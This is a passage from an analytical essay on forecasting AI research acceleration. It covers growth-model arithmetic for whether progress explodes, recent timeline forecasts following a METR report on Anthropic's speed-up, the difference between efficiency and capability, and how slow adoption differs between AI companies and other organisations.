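A simplified example shows how much depends on the condition. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress every year, measured at the old rate. If every further two years' worth doubles the pace, the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and the pace becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling instead needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a year, and Anthropic makes six years' worth of progress in two years. If AI's help only just offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the pace stays the same, and Anthropic makes four years' worth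 of progress in two years.

All three futures could follow the same past year. In the third, AI still improves twice as fast as it used to, which many people would call rapid.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made more detailed forecasts for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They estimated when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, all of them expected this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

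Most of the simple extrapolations point to between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full growth model gives a median of February 2027, counting only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The forecast is later if those futures must also have a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The methods share much of their evidence, since several start from METR's report or from Anthropic's figures on its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

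Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of AI raising the pace 1.7 times by November. METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, but he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

A result this surprising should also raise some doubt about the measurement. Suppose METR would certainly report such a speed-up if it were real, and would report one by mistake 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to about 29% after seeing METR's report. Lifland and colleagues have good reasons to go higher, including similar estimates from Anthropic, and they suspect their model was wrong. But keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate assumes that estimate is correct, even though METR would not have been surprised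 by a factor of 1.3.

Researchers had already shortened their timelines for AI progress. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's pilot study of forecasters, started from the possibility that AI agents would match people at months-long research projects in under a decade. In a newer trend, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every three months, and Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would be able to complete months-long projects by mid-2028 if this continued. METR also took seriously the economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

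### How much one year can show about r

The growth equation makes it possible to work out what a year like Anthropic's last one would reveal. The rate at which software improves depends on A^(−β) × E^λ. Counting every change in doublings,

change in the rate = λ × change in effort − β × change in software

Even perfect measurements from a single year would not be enough to tell whether progress is about to accelerate. Suppose that in one year the software doubled four times, research effort doubled five times, and the rate of improvement doubled once. Then 5λ − 4β must equal 1. This is true if λ and β are both 1, which makes r exactly 1, but also if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes r 1.2.

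The public evidence on research effort at Anthropic, such as the staff polls, is also too rough to rule out a fourfold error, which is the difference between five doublings of effort and seven. If effort doubled seven times and β is 1, then λ and r are both 0.71, and progress slows once AI does all the research.

Data from several years would help if effort and progress changed by different amounts each year, because each year would then add another equation. The data would help less if the relationship between effort and progress was changing, which is likely while AI takes over more kinds of work. Whether an explosion happens also depends on the value that applies when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and no company has been in that position.

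The year does provide some evidence about r. Davidson concludes that each step in AI capability has added more research labour than expected, and that some of the progress may also have come more easily. Both make acceleration more likely. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a serious limit and that "it could still go either way". This uncertainty seems to fit the evidence better than a firm date for an explosion. There is much stronger evidence that the pace is faster now than that it will keep rising by itself.

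### Total progress and a single gap

None of these models has a term for learning a job over months. A is one number for all AI software, and in the most common version it measures efficiency, so doubling A means running twice as many copies of the same system. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. If an agent that handles invoices loses what it learned at the end of each session, running a thousand copies doesn't fix that.

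*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models improvements in efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency increases the number of automated researchers, while capability determines which tasks they can do. People limit progress if capability stalls, and if efficiency stalls, a fixed number of automated researchers faces ever harder problems. Rapid growth in one does not guarantee growth in the other, and closing a particular gap depends mainly on capability.

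A more basic problem with using the equation to predict when on-the-job learning will arrive is that it assumes from the start that AI can do all the work of AI research. A good researcher spends months learning which experiments tend to mislead, which results to distrust and what colleagues have already tried. If AI needs to be able to learn this way to do research, the gap has to close before the equation applies. On-the-job learning would then be part of the slow 20%, and how quickly the gap closes would help determine when an explosion could begin. If AI doesn't need this ability, perhaps because good notes are enough, automated researchers might reach full speed without it and work on it afterwards.

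They could then try many more ideas for closing the gap, but each trial would still take months unless they found a quick test that predicts its result. Finding such a test may matter more than the value of r. Conversely, a single gap can close quickly even if r is below 1, because one good method may be enough.

Closing a capability gap in the laboratory does not by itself change how people work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which a single measure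 of total progress would hide.

The argument about slow adoption applies more to an accounts department than to an AI company. Before an accounts department can use an agent, it has to give the agent access to its records, decide who is responsible for a wrong payment and persuade the clerks to explain what they know. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore delay most of AI's economic effects while doing little to slow AI research.
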